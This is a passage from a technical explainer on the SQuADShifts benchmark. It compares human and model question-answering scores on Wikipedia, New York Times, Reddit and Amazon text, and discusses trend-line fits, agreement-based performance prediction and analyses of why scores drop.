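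| Amazon | 92.6 (91.3 to 93.9) | 92.4 (91.1 to 93.7) | 91.2 (89.6 to 92.8) | 92.1 |

All three readers scored lower on New-Wiki than on SQuAD, and their mean fell by 2.7 points, exactly as much as XLNet's score. Nobody had selected these readers for their past scores on SQuAD, so adaptive overfitting can't explain their loss. New-Wiki must be slightly harder, or have slightly worse reference answers, at least for anyone already near the top scores. So the distribution gap between SQuAD and New-Wiki isn't quite zero, even though Miller and colleagues call the effect of their changes to the procedure negligible.

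Comparing BERT-Large Baseline with human readers is a more direct test. The human lead shrinks from 2.4 points on SQuAD to 1.6 on fresh Wikipedia questions. It should have grown if competition had inflated the model's SQuAD score, though the human scores are too imprecise to rule out inflation of about a point.

### The comparison that the averages hide

In the abstract of their 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Miller and colleagues write that the human baseline shows "little to no drop in new domains". This description fits a comparison with New-Wiki better than one with SQuAD. People score 2.9 points lower on Reddit and 3.0 lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, but they also score 2.7 points lower on New-Wiki, where the domain hasn't changed. Their scores on Reddit and Amazon are only 0.2 and 0.3 points below their New-Wiki score, so almost none of their loss seems to come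 from reading posts or reviews.

The models' scores follow a very different pattern. BERT-Large Baseline scores 9.6 F1 points lower on Reddit than on New-Wiki, and 10.0 points lower on Amazon. Its error, measured as 100 minus F1, more than doubles from 9.2 on New-Wiki to 19.2 on Amazon, while human error rises from 7.6 to 7.9.

| Test set | Human mean | BERT-Large Baseline | Human lead over BERT | SpanBERT | Human lead over SpanBERT |
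|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 95.1 | 92.7 | 2.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 |
| New-Wiki | 92.4 | 90.8 | 1.6 | 92.3 | 0.1 |
| New York Times | 95.0 | 90.6 | 4.4 | 92.4 | 2.6 |
| Reddit | 92.2 | 81.2 | 11.0 | 85.4 | 6.8 |
| Amazon | 92.1 | 80.8 | 11.3 | 84.8 | 7.3 |

The human readers' lead varies by model. SpanBERT is practically level with them on both sets of Wikipedia questions but about seven points behind on posts and reviews. The readers' lead on reviews is strong evidence that those questions have answers a reader can find, and that the workers usually marked the answers correctly. If the Amazon questions were simply ambiguous, the readers would have lost ten points too.

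BERT-Large Baseline scores almost the same on the New York Times set as on New-Wiki, but people score 2.6 points higher on the New York Times set. If that set is that much easier, or its reference answers that much better, BERT should have gained too, so newspaper prose may still be harder for the model. People may score higher partly because more of the answers are people's names. In the original SQuAD data, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that crowdworkers scored 95.4 F1 on such answers and 82.4 on verb phrases, where it is less obvious which words to include.

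New-Wiki may also be a somewhat unrepresentative control, since it covers so few articles and hand-cleaning raised its scores so much. If we start from the newspaper set instead, people lose 2.8 points on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon, while BERT-Large Baseline loses 9.4 and 9.8. Informal text could therefore lower human scores by anywhere from nothing to about three points. With either set as the starting point, BERT loses more than three times as much as people do.

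### How far to trust three readers

Each reader's score has a margin of roughly ±1.3 points. The margin for the mean is about ±0.8 if the three readers answered different questions, but could be nearly as wide as a single reader's if they answered the same ones. In the second case, the difference between the human scores on New-Wiki and Reddit would have a margin of about ±2 points. An error of that size could hide a real effect of the Reddit text on people, but it is far too small to explain BERT's drop in score.

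A margin of this kind accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of people, and three researchers who had just built the test sets are an unusual group. They were motivated and highly educated, and they knew which result would make their paper more interesting. They could also tell which set they were working on, since a product review is easy to distinguish from an encyclopedia article. A few good readers are still enough to show that the questions are answerable, but showing that people in general read Reddit posts as reliably as Wikipedia would require many more readers, including some who rarely use Reddit.

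Giving the human readers practice questions was fair, because the models had also trained on SQuAD questions. Without practice, a reader might lose points just because their answers were longer than SQuAD's usual ones. All the practice questions came from Wikipedia, as did the models' SQuAD training data, so neither included posts or reviews.

Only the comparison with the original SQuAD uses different sets for people and models. The readers answered development questions, because the test set is secret, while the models' scores come from the test set. The two sets are about equally hard for models but may not be for people. In version 1.0 of the data, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 90.5 F1 on the development set and 86.8 on the test set, although their own model scored 51.0 on both. If the test set really were 3.7 points harder for people, the three readers would have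 scored about 91.4 on it, and their loss on New-Wiki would disappear.

This is probably not true of version 1.1. Stanford lists a human score of 91.2 for the version 1.1 test set, close to the development figure from version 1.0. Either way, the comparisons among the four new sets avoid the problem, since people and models answered questions from the same sets.

Researchers could test the human result with existing data. Every new question has answers from several crowdworkers, so one worker's answer can be scored against the others', as Rajpurkar and colleagues did for SQuAD. The absolute scores would be too low, for reasons related to the original baseline, but the differences between the four sets would be based on many people instead of three.

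### The original human baseline and claims of superhuman reading

The human score on the SQuAD leaderboard came from the crowdworkers who supplied the reference answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the remaining answers. They noted that mismatches came mostly from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough", and rarely from real disagreement.

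This method puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose two workers mark "monsoon trough" and the third marks a longer phrase. If the longer phrase is used as the human prediction, it is compared only with the two shorter answers, and its F1 is 0.67. If a model gives the same phrase, it is compared with all three answers, including the identical one, and scores 1. Miller and colleagues' readers didn't have this disadvantage, because their answers were separate from the references.

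The three readers' mean of 95.1 is 3.9 points higher than the leaderboard's human score. BERT became the first single model to exceed the leaderboard's human score in October 2018. XLNet matched the readers' mean in May 2019, and LUKE became the first single model to exceed it, by 0.3 points, in April 2020. The highest score on the version 1.1 leaderboard, 95.7, is still within the readers' margin of error. On SQuAD's own questions, the best models were about as good as a practised reader, and there is no good evidence that they were better.

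In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against such claims. They note that the best systems beat the human exact-match score by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, and argue that neither figure means much. They write that the human score on 1.1 is probably too low because it compares one arbitrary worker with two others, and that the workers' modest pay may not have encouraged careful work. For 2.0, Stanford collected nearly five answers per question and took the majority answer as the human one, so the two human scores measure different things.

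They found worse problems in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. Its creators often measured human performance on 100 questions, while systems had to answer the whole test set. For one yes-or-no reading task, people saw only 3% of the questions. Some reference answers were also wrong, and a person has no way to guess these errors, while a model may learn them from patterns in the training data.

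Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown either that language models are superhuman or that people are better, because the right experiments were missing. The SQuADShifts scores partly fill that gap for extractive question answering. On posts and reviews, three practised readers clearly beat every model that Miller and colleagues tested in 2020, though this comparison does not cover later models.

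The same critics recommend that researchers train people properly, pay them well, describe who they are and publish their individual answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, similarly requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the AI's. The SQuADShifts baseline does fairly well by these rules. Miller and colleagues report who the readers were, how they practised, what each of them scored and that the human SQuAD scores come from the development set. The baseline's main weakness is recruitment. A better one would keep the 500 practice questions but use a few dozen readers with no stake in the result, and give all of them questions from every source, so that differences between readers couldn't be mistaken for differences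 between texts.

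## Fitting the line that links old and new scores

One model's loss on product reviews doesn't reliably predict another's. On the Amazon set, BERT-Large Baseline lost 11.9 F1 points, while an older model lost 21.0 and a newer one lost 9.2. Miller and colleagues found a pattern in the losses by testing all the models they could run on the same test sets and fitting a line to the scores.

### Running the testbed

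A testbed is a collection of models evaluated on the same tests. Miller and colleagues used the original CodaLab submissions as their testbed and ran them unchanged. If they had rebuilt the models, their own mistakes could have lowered the scores.

All 107 listed SQuAD models have scores on the Amazon set, but 99 have them on the New York Times set and 91 on the Reddit set, because some of the old software wouldn't run on every set. The averages for the three sets therefore cover slightly different groups of models.

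Each model becomes a point on a plot. Its horizontal position $x_i$ is its F1 on the SQuAD test set, taken from the leaderboard, and its vertical position $y_i$ is its F1 on the new set. Ordinary least squares then finds the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that minimise the squared vertical distances from the points to the line:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_i (y_i - a x_i - b)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - a x_i - b)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

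$R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and $\bar y$ is the average new score.

| Test set | Mean F1 drop | F1 slope | F1 $R^2$ | Mean EM drop | EM slope | EM $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 5.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 20.0 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 24.8 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

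Exact match falls further than F1 on every set, but the order of the sets is the same on both measures.

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.89, individual models can differ a lot. The models' SQuAD scores have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, which puts a typical model about 3 points above or below the Amazon line and only about 1 point from the New York Times line. Two ensembles, AVIQA-v2 and Conductor-net, both score 85.5 on SQuAD, but on Amazon product reviews the first scores 70.3 and the second 62.3.

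The points are also not fully independent. The testbed includes five versions of MARS and at least eleven models with BiDAF in their names, and related models tend to fail on the same questions. The usual margin of error for a slope assumes independent points, so it would be too narrow here. Refitting the line with one family of models left out at a time would show whether the slope changes.

### What a slope above 1 means

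A model that scores one point higher than another on SQuAD scores on average 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews, so its drop is 0.36 points smaller. AllenNLP BiDAF, which scores 77.2 on SQuAD, drops 21.0 points on Amazon, while XLNet-123, which scores 94.9, drops 9.2. Miller and colleagues describe the drops as "nearly uniform" in their discussion, but their Amazon results contradict this.

The mean drop therefore depends on which models are in the testbed. The models here average about 84 on SQuAD. If they averaged five points higher, the Amazon line would give a mean drop of about 15.6 instead of 17.4 on the same reviews.

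The gap also won't close if SQuAD scores keep rising along the line. A least-squares line passes through the average point, which for Amazon is about 84 on SQuAD and 67 on reviews. If we extend the line, it reaches only about 88 on reviews at a perfect SQuAD score.

Newer models lose fewer F1 points than older ones, but this doesn't show that they are more robust, because they also start with less error. Measured by the relative increase in error (100 minus F1), the change of text from SQuAD to Amazon affects XLNet-123 more than the older AllenNLP BiDAF. XLNet-123's error almost triples, from 5.1 to 14.3, while BiDAF's nearly doubles, from 22.8 to 43.8.

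### Fitting the line on a probit scale

A straight line also has the wrong shape for the raw scores, because the trend gets steeper at higher scores. Between AllenNLP BiDAF and a model called Jenga, SQuAD F1 rises by 5.6 points and Amazon F1 by 7.9, a slope of 1.4. Between BERT-Large Baseline and XLNet-123, SQuAD F1 rises by 2.2 points and Amazon F1 by 4.9, a slope of 2.2.

The probit scale straightens this curve by stretching the axes near 0 and 100. It replaces a score $p$, written as a fraction, with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A score of 50 becomes 0, 69 becomes 0.5, 84 becomes 1 and 93 becomes 1.5. Going from 84 to 93 therefore counts for as much as going from 50 to 69, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain. The line is now

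$$\Phi^{-1}(y) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b$$

Two models are enough to show the arithmetic:

1. AllenNLP BiDAF scores 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.772) = 0.745$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.562) = 0.156$.
2. BERT-Large Baseline scores 92.7 and 80.8, which become 1.454 and 0.871.
3. The slope is $(0.871 - 0.156)/(1.454 - 0.745) \approx 1.01$, and the intercept is $0.156 - 1.01 \times 0.745 \approx -0.596$.
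4. Jenga scores 82.8 on SQuAD, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.828) = 0.946$. The line gives $1.01 \times 0.946 - 0.596 \approx 0.359$ for Amazon.
5. Converting back, $\Phi(0.359) = 0.640$, a predicted F1 of 64.0.

Jenga scored 64.1. A straight line through the same two models' raw scores predicts 65.1. The table compares the two lines on three more models.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Straight line predicts | Probit line predicts | Actual Amazon F1 |
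|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQA | 64.0 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

This is only an illustration with two hand-picked models, and the near-perfect prediction for Jenga is partly luck. An ensemble called Mixed model has the same SQuAD score as Jenga, 82.8, but got 62.2 on Amazon. Both lines also predict UQA's scores badly, since UQA is much weaker than either of the models used to draw them.

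Using the whole testbed, Miller and colleagues report these fits on the probit scale:

| Test set | F1 slope | F1 $R^2$ | EM slope | EM $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Reddit | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Amazon | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

For F1, the probit scale fits clearly better on Amazon and somewhat better on Reddit. It fits very slightly worse on the New York Times set, where scores fall so little that the curve hardly matters.

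On the probit scale, all the slopes are below 1. On Reddit, stronger models lose fewer F1 points than weaker ones but more probit units, so whether progress on SQuAD has narrowed the gap depends on the scale. On Amazon, the loss in probit units is nearly constant, at 0.59 for AllenNLP BiDAF and 0.57 for XLNet-123, although BiDAF lost more than twice as many F1 points. The raw slope of 1.36 therefore comes mostly from measuring a roughly constant loss on a scale that ends at 100.

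The probit line is best treated as a convenient curve that happens to fit, because there is no deep reason for F1 to follow a normal curve. The probit scale suits proportions, such as the share of questions a model gets right, because you can imagine that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that a model answers the questions below its own level. F1 is an average of partial credits, so a score of 80 could mean that four fifths of the answers are perfect and the rest score zero, or that every answer is slightly too long. Exact match is a true proportion, yet the probit scale improves its fit less than F1's.

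### Models far from the line, and people

XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, loses 10.7 F1 points on the New York Times set (from 95.1 to 84.4) and 39 points of exact match (from 89.9 to 50.9). XLNet-123, a variant of the same model, loses only 2.2 F1 points and 3.7 points of exact match.

The gap between XLNet's exact-match and F1 scores suggests what went wrong. About 49% of its answers aren't exact matches, and for its overall F1 to be 84.4, those answers must average about 68, compared with about 45 for BERT-Large Baseline. So XLNet's extra errors are mostly near misses that start or end in the wrong place, or differ from the reference by a word or so. This looks more like a fault in how the program handles newspaper text than poor reading comprehension. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual characters, such as typographic punctuation, but the drop persisted after they converted these to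 plain ones, and the cause remains unknown.

XLNet's exact match on the New York Times set is more than 30 points below the line. Because least squares uses squared distances, this one model probably accounts for most of the scatter that lowers the testbed's $R^2$ to 0.83. Plotting the points before trusting the statistics helps to catch such outliers. A researcher who had tested only the best model on the leaderboard would have concluded that newspaper text is a serious problem for SQuAD models, though it is a minor one for nearly all of them.

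Some weak models are far above the line. UnsupervisedQA V1 scores 54.7 on SQuAD and 45.0 on Amazon, where the straight line would put it near 27. Its name suggests that it learned without SQuAD's human-written questions. If so, it was less fitted to SQuAD, and its score fell less when the text changed. The line describes models trained on SQuAD and may not hold for models that learned the task another way.

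The three human readers are also above the models' line on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets, and almost exactly on it for New-Wiki. For their SQuAD score of 95.1, the straight lines predict roughly 91.5 on the New York Times set, 83 on Reddit and 81.5 on Amazon. The readers scored between 3.5 and 10.5 points higher. Part of their lead on Amazon comes from fitting a straight line to points that curve. The two-model probit line predicts about 86 there, which is still 6 points below the human score.

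### Why the points form a line

Nobody has a complete explanation for the linear trend. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, observe that models tend to get the same questions right. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of questions if their errors were unrelated, but real models overlap more. Mania and Sra prove that a linear trend must then appear unless the shift is large. People probably find different questions hard, which would explain why their scores don't follow the models' line. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simpler illustration, in which both tests mix the same easy and hard items in different proportions, so the scores are linearly related. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a later study that John Miller also led, constructs shifts that produce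 a line when the data follow a normal distribution. None of these papers derives its explanation for F1 on marked spans.

### Do rankings agree on other benchmarks?

SQuADShifts changes only the source text. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared 32 benchmarks to see whether progress on SQuAD carries over to question-answering datasets that differ in many ways at once. Nelson Liu, the first author, had also supplied many of the models in the SQuADShifts testbed.

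The experiment differs from SQuADShifts because Liu and colleagues trained each model afresh on every benchmark before testing it there. They used 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, including BiDAF, BERT and SpanBERT, to find out whether a better design for SQuAD is also a better design elsewhere. A model trained only on SQuAD can do badly on another dataset even if its design would work well there after retraining.

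They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of approaches, you check whether both benchmarks prefer the same one, and then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give a value of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. As a rough guide, the researchers count values above 0.8 as high. The comparisons below between SQuAD and five other datasets use exact match as the score.

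| Benchmark | How it differs from SQuAD | $\tau$ with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Very short passages | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles, questions written from summaries | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Real queries from search logs | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic | 0.77 |

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.87 between SQuAD and NewsQA means that roughly 12 pairs are in opposite order on the two datasets. For DROP the number is about 22. This agreement is high for datasets with such different questions, and it suggests that years of competition on SQuAD produced designs that also work well on other datasets. Even a much smaller training set gives nearly the same ranking. With 20,000 of SQuAD's training questions, $\tau$ with the ranking from the full training set is 0.94, and with 1,000 questions it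 is 0.77.

Agreement is weaker on two large sets of fill-in-the-blank questions. On one built from CNN stories ($\tau$ = 0.82), two versions of a model called DocumentReader do unexpectedly badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that part of the model's text preparation was designed around SQuAD, and a similar fault may have affected XLNet. For the other set, ReCoRD ($\tau$ = 0.79), the creators deleted every question that one strong model of the time answered correctly. Approaches weaker than that model do not rank as they do on SQuAD, while stronger ones still do. Selecting questions that a model fails can therefore disrupt a ranking even when the text is real.

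The ranking carries over to many tasks with the same format, but not to bAbI, a set of artificial tasks whose text a program generates from a simulated world.

Rank agreement also provides less information than a fitted line. If every approach lost 30 points on a new benchmark, $\tau$ could still be 1. Rank agreement helps you to choose a design, but not to judge whether the result will be good enough to use.

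### Predicting new scores without labels

To fit the line for a new source of text, you need correct answers for that text, and once you have them you could just score your model directly. The line is much more useful if you can fit it with unlabelled questions. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a way to do this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), working mainly with image classifiers.

Models can be compared with one another instead of with the correct answers. For question answering, the agreement between two models is the F1 of one model's answers when the other's are used as the references. On many datasets, plotting each pair's agreement on the new data against its agreement on the old data gives a line on the probit scale, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

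ALine-S, the simpler version of the method, fits the agreement line and then applies it to each model's known SQuAD score. Suppose pairs of models that agree at 80 F1 on SQuAD agree at 60 on some new text, and pairs that agree at 90 on SQuAD agree at 75 on the new text. On the probit scale, the line through these invented values has a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.55. A model that scores 85 on SQuAD should then score about 67 on the new text. This estimate doesn't require anyone to mark answers on the new text.

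A second version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others on the new text. For models $f$ and $g$, let $s$ be a score and $A$ their agreement, all on the probit scale. Then

$$\frac{s_{\text{new}}(f) + s_{\text{new}}(g)}{2} \approx A_{\text{new}}(f,g) + a\left(\frac{s_{\text{old}}(f)+s_{\text{old}}(g)}{2} - A_{\text{old}}(f,g)\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and least squares finds the new scores that best fit all of them. The method needs at least three models.

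Predicting accuracy from agreement between models doesn't always work, but the user can usually tell in advance, because a scattered agreement plot is a sign that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. Baek and colleagues observed that where accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, $R^2$ was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

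*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests the method on all four SQuADShifts sets, using GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models fine-tuned on SQuAD. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score. ATC and DOC-Feat are rival methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence in its answers.

| Test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC-Feat |
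|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-Wiki | 6.33 | 6.58 | 5.18 | 7.50 |
| New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| Reddit | 3.61 | 3.48 | 19.06 | 9.18 |
| Amazon | 3.61 | 4.93 | 24.35 | 7.31 |

An error of 3.61% on a true score of 80 is about 3 points, roughly how far a typical model in the 2020 testbed lies from the Amazon line. That is good for a method that uses no reference answers. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the confidence methods can't estimate F1 and had to predict exact match instead.

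New-Wiki is the exception. Models in the 2020 testbed lost an average of 1.5 points there, so assuming no change would have given an error of about 2%. The later study used different models, but the method's error of more than 6% on New-Wiki, the easiest of the four sets, suggests that it is worth using only when a substantial drop is likely.

The choice of models matters as well. Many users have only one pretrained model and would produce the others by fine-tuning it several times. The researchers varied one source of randomness at a time, using GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M:

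| What differs between the runs | Error on Reddit (%) | Error on Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the span-marking layer | 3.48 | 6.34 |
| Order of the training questions | 9.59 | 10.30 |
| Which 10% of the training questions each run uses | 13.94 | 16.21 |

The span-marking layer corresponds to the vectors $S$ and $E$ in BERT. If all the runs start with the same weights in this layer, they keep making the same mistakes as each other on unfamiliar text. Their agreement then stays high while their accuracy falls, so the method underestimates the drop.

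The fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models all lie on one accuracy line, even though they were pretrained on different mixtures of text, some of which included Reddit posts. The same researchers also tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open language model, from different stages of its pretraining, without training them on SQuAD's questions. The checkpoints' SQuAD scores correlated only weakly with their new scores, and the same was true of the agreements. A line fitted to fine-tuned models therefore may not hold for a language model that answers from a prompt.

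## Looking for the cause of the drop on Reddit posts and product reviews

The trend line predicts roughly how many points a SQuAD model will lose on posts and reviews, but it doesn't explain the loss. Miller and colleagues sorted the questions in five different ways, and each time found that only a small part of the loss came from the new sets having more of the kinds of question that models already answer poorly on Wikipedia.

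### The reweighting test

The method has four steps:

1. Sort SQuAD's development questions into categories, for example by type of answer.
2. Calculate the model's F1 on each category.
3. Sort the new set's questions in the same way and work out what share falls into each category.
4. Average the SQuAD scores from step 2, using the shares from step 3 as weights.

The result is the score the model would get if only the mix of questions had changed. In Miller and colleagues' example, half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases and half are places, and a model scores 100 on the noun phrases and 75 on the places, or 87.5 overall. If a new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5, so the new mix lowers the predicted score by 5 points.

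A reweighted score can't be lower than the model's score on its worst category. In this example, no mix of categories could bring the prediction below 75.

### What the categories explain

Differences in answer types explain only a small part of the drop on Reddit. Reweighting by answer type predicts an average loss of 2 to 3 points there, but models actually lost 14.0. Answer types were worth checking because the early logistic regression model of Rajpurkar and colleagues scored 72.1 F1 on dates but only 37.9 on adjective phrases and 31.2 on verb phrases, and reviews have more adjective phrases than Wikipedia does.

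Syntactic divergence measures how much the grammatical structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculate it from parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. They start from an anchor, a word that appears in both the question and the answer sentence. They then trace one path from the anchor to the question word, such as "who", in the question's tree, and another from the anchor to the answer in the answer sentence's tree. The divergence is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one path into the other. If there are several anchors, they use the lowest value.

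One SQuAD question is who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak, and according to the passage, students "thronged" there. In both sentences, the path from "Wittenberg" goes to the verb and then to its subject, so the divergence is 0 even though the verbs differ. Another question is what impact an education movement had on the presence of skilled workers, but the passage mentions only an increase in such workers during the movement. The divergence for this question is 6.

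The logistic regression model did worse as divergence increased, but people did not. However, reweighting by divergence predicts a loss of only 1.9 points on Reddit. The Reddit and Amazon sets have slightly more questions with a divergence of 1 or 2 than SQuAD, so their questions are not unusually convoluted.

The test of the reasoning that questions require uses the 192 hand-labelled questions from each set. A question can belong to more than one category.

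| Reasoning type (% of questions) | SQuAD | New-Wiki | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge needed to match the wording | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 20.3 |
| Combining several sentences | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Matching synonyms | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| Different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 46.4 | 53.1 |
| Ambiguous | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

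Having to combine several sentences can't be the main cause of the drop. The New York Times set has as many questions that require this as the Amazon set does, but models lose only 3.8 points on it, compared with 17.4 on Amazon.

Questions that require world knowledge are the only category clearly more common in both difficult sets than in the others. One SQuAD example is about "governing bodies", and its answer sentence mentions the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, so a reader has to know that these are governing bodies. The share of such questions is 12 percentage points higher on Reddit than on SQuAD. For that increase alone to lower the overall score by 14 points, models would have to score about 117 points lower on these questions than on the rest, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 100.

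Reweighting by reasoning type predicts almost no loss. This is the least precise of the tests, because the category has only 16 questions (8.3% of 192), too few to measure a model's score on it reliably. The test could easily miss a loss of a point or two.

Passage length also explains little of the drop. Reweighting by the number of words or sentences barely changes the predicted scores. *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain* (Lyu, Foster and Graham, 2022) reached a similar result by training BERT separately on SQuAD's shorter and longer passages. With enough training questions, the two models did about equally well on both shorter and longer passages.

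Even together, the largest predictions add up to less than 5 of the 14 points on Reddit. That sum is probably too high, because the categories overlap. A question whose answer is a verb phrase may also have high syntactic divergence, and the sum would count its difficulty twice.

### Disagreement and faulty answers

On all the new sets, not just New-Wiki, models lost proportionally less on questions where more workers had given the same answer.

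This could mean that unreliable reference answers cause much of the drop. But workers also agree more on easy questions, such as those asking for a date, so agreement measures difficulty as well as answer quality.

Hand-cleaning changed the models' average score on Amazon by less than 0.1 points and left their ranking the same, so unreliable answers can't be the cause of the large drop on product reviews.

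### What reweighting cannot detect

Reweighting assumes that a question about a person is equally hard in an encyclopedia article and in a Reddit post. To see what this leaves out, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of category $k$ in SQuAD and in the new set, and let $s_k$ and $t_k$ be the model's F1 on that category in each. The total drop is then

$$\sum_k p_k s_k - \sum_k q_k t_k = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,s_k + \sum_k q_k\,(s_k - t_k)$$

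The first sum on the right is the effect of the new mix, which is all that reweighting measures. The second is the loss within categories. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 90 on noun phrases and 60 on places in the new set. Its overall score is then 69, a drop of 18.5 points. The new mix accounts for 5 of these points, and the other 13.5 come from both categories becoming harder.

When questions are grouped by answer type, 11 to 12 of the 14 points lost on Reddit come from models doing worse within the same types, even those they handle well on Wikipedia. Questions that require world knowledge could also be harder on Reddit. A question that depends on what a governing body is may be easy for a model trained on Wikipedia, while one that depends on what a gamer means by a nickname may not be, although both would get the same label.

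Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more general version of this calculation. It deals with a further problem, which is that some kinds of example may hardly occur in the training data, leaving no old score to compare with. They train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and give the most weight to examples that could plausibly have come from either. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an example in the old and new data, its weight in this shared group is proportional to

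$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

They then split the drop into three parts:

- an increase in familiar but difficult examples
- worse performance on examples common to both sources
- poor performance on examples that are rare or absent in the old data

If the drop occurs only because the new data contain more of the familiar difficult cases, giving those cases more weight in training may be enough. If the model does worse on examples that look the same as before, it probably needs new labelled data or additional information.

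Cai and colleagues tried the method on census records and satellite images. On SQuADShifts, a classifier given the passages could probably tell a Reddit post from a Wikipedia article almost every time, which would leave almost nothing in the shared group. It would be better to give the classifier only features of the questions and answers.

### Harder text or failed transfer?

A model can score lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD because its training on Wikipedia doesn't carry over, or because reviews are harder for any model, including one trained on them. Comparing the two scores doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

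Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, propose also comparing a model's score on a new source with the score of a model trained on that source. If a model scores 90 on its own source and 75 on a new one, and a model trained on the new source scores 80 there, then 10 of the 15 lost points reflect harder material and 5 reflect failed transfer. Across more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks, they found that a move to harder material often explains a large drop. Their question-answering data came from different topics within SQuAD 2.0, so the finding may not extend to a move from Wikipedia to reviews.

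Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023) ran something close to this comparison on SQuADShifts in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, separately on each source and tested it on the same source. Crowdworkers wrote the training questions in one version, and in another the questions came from BART, a pretrained language model that had learned from SQuAD to write questions and answers.

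| Training questions (average per source) | New-Wiki F1 | New York Times F1 | Reddit F1 | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,141 written by people | 55.6 | 61.4 | 50.1 | 45.9 |
| 11,752 generated by BART | 54.1 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 53.6 |

With human-written questions, the Amazon model scored 9.7 points lower on reviews than the New-Wiki model did on Wikipedia. BERT-Large Baseline, trained on SQuAD, has a 10.0-point gap between the same two test sets. This looks like strong evidence that reviews are harder for such models.

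The second row of the table makes this much less certain. With nearly four times as many training questions, the difference between New-Wiki and Amazon shrinks to half a point. Much of the disadvantage in the first row may therefore come from too few training examples. All of these scores are also so low that they are weak evidence about a model that scores above 90 on SQuAD.

### Training on the new text

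Another way to look for the cause is to give a model what it may lack and see whether the drop shrinks. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. They trained it first on existing extractive question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and then on questions that a program called Bonito had generated from the SQuADShifts passages.

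| Training | New York Times F1 | Reddit F1 | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 82.6 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Existing datasets, then generated questions on the new text | 82.4 | 74.9 | 76.0 |

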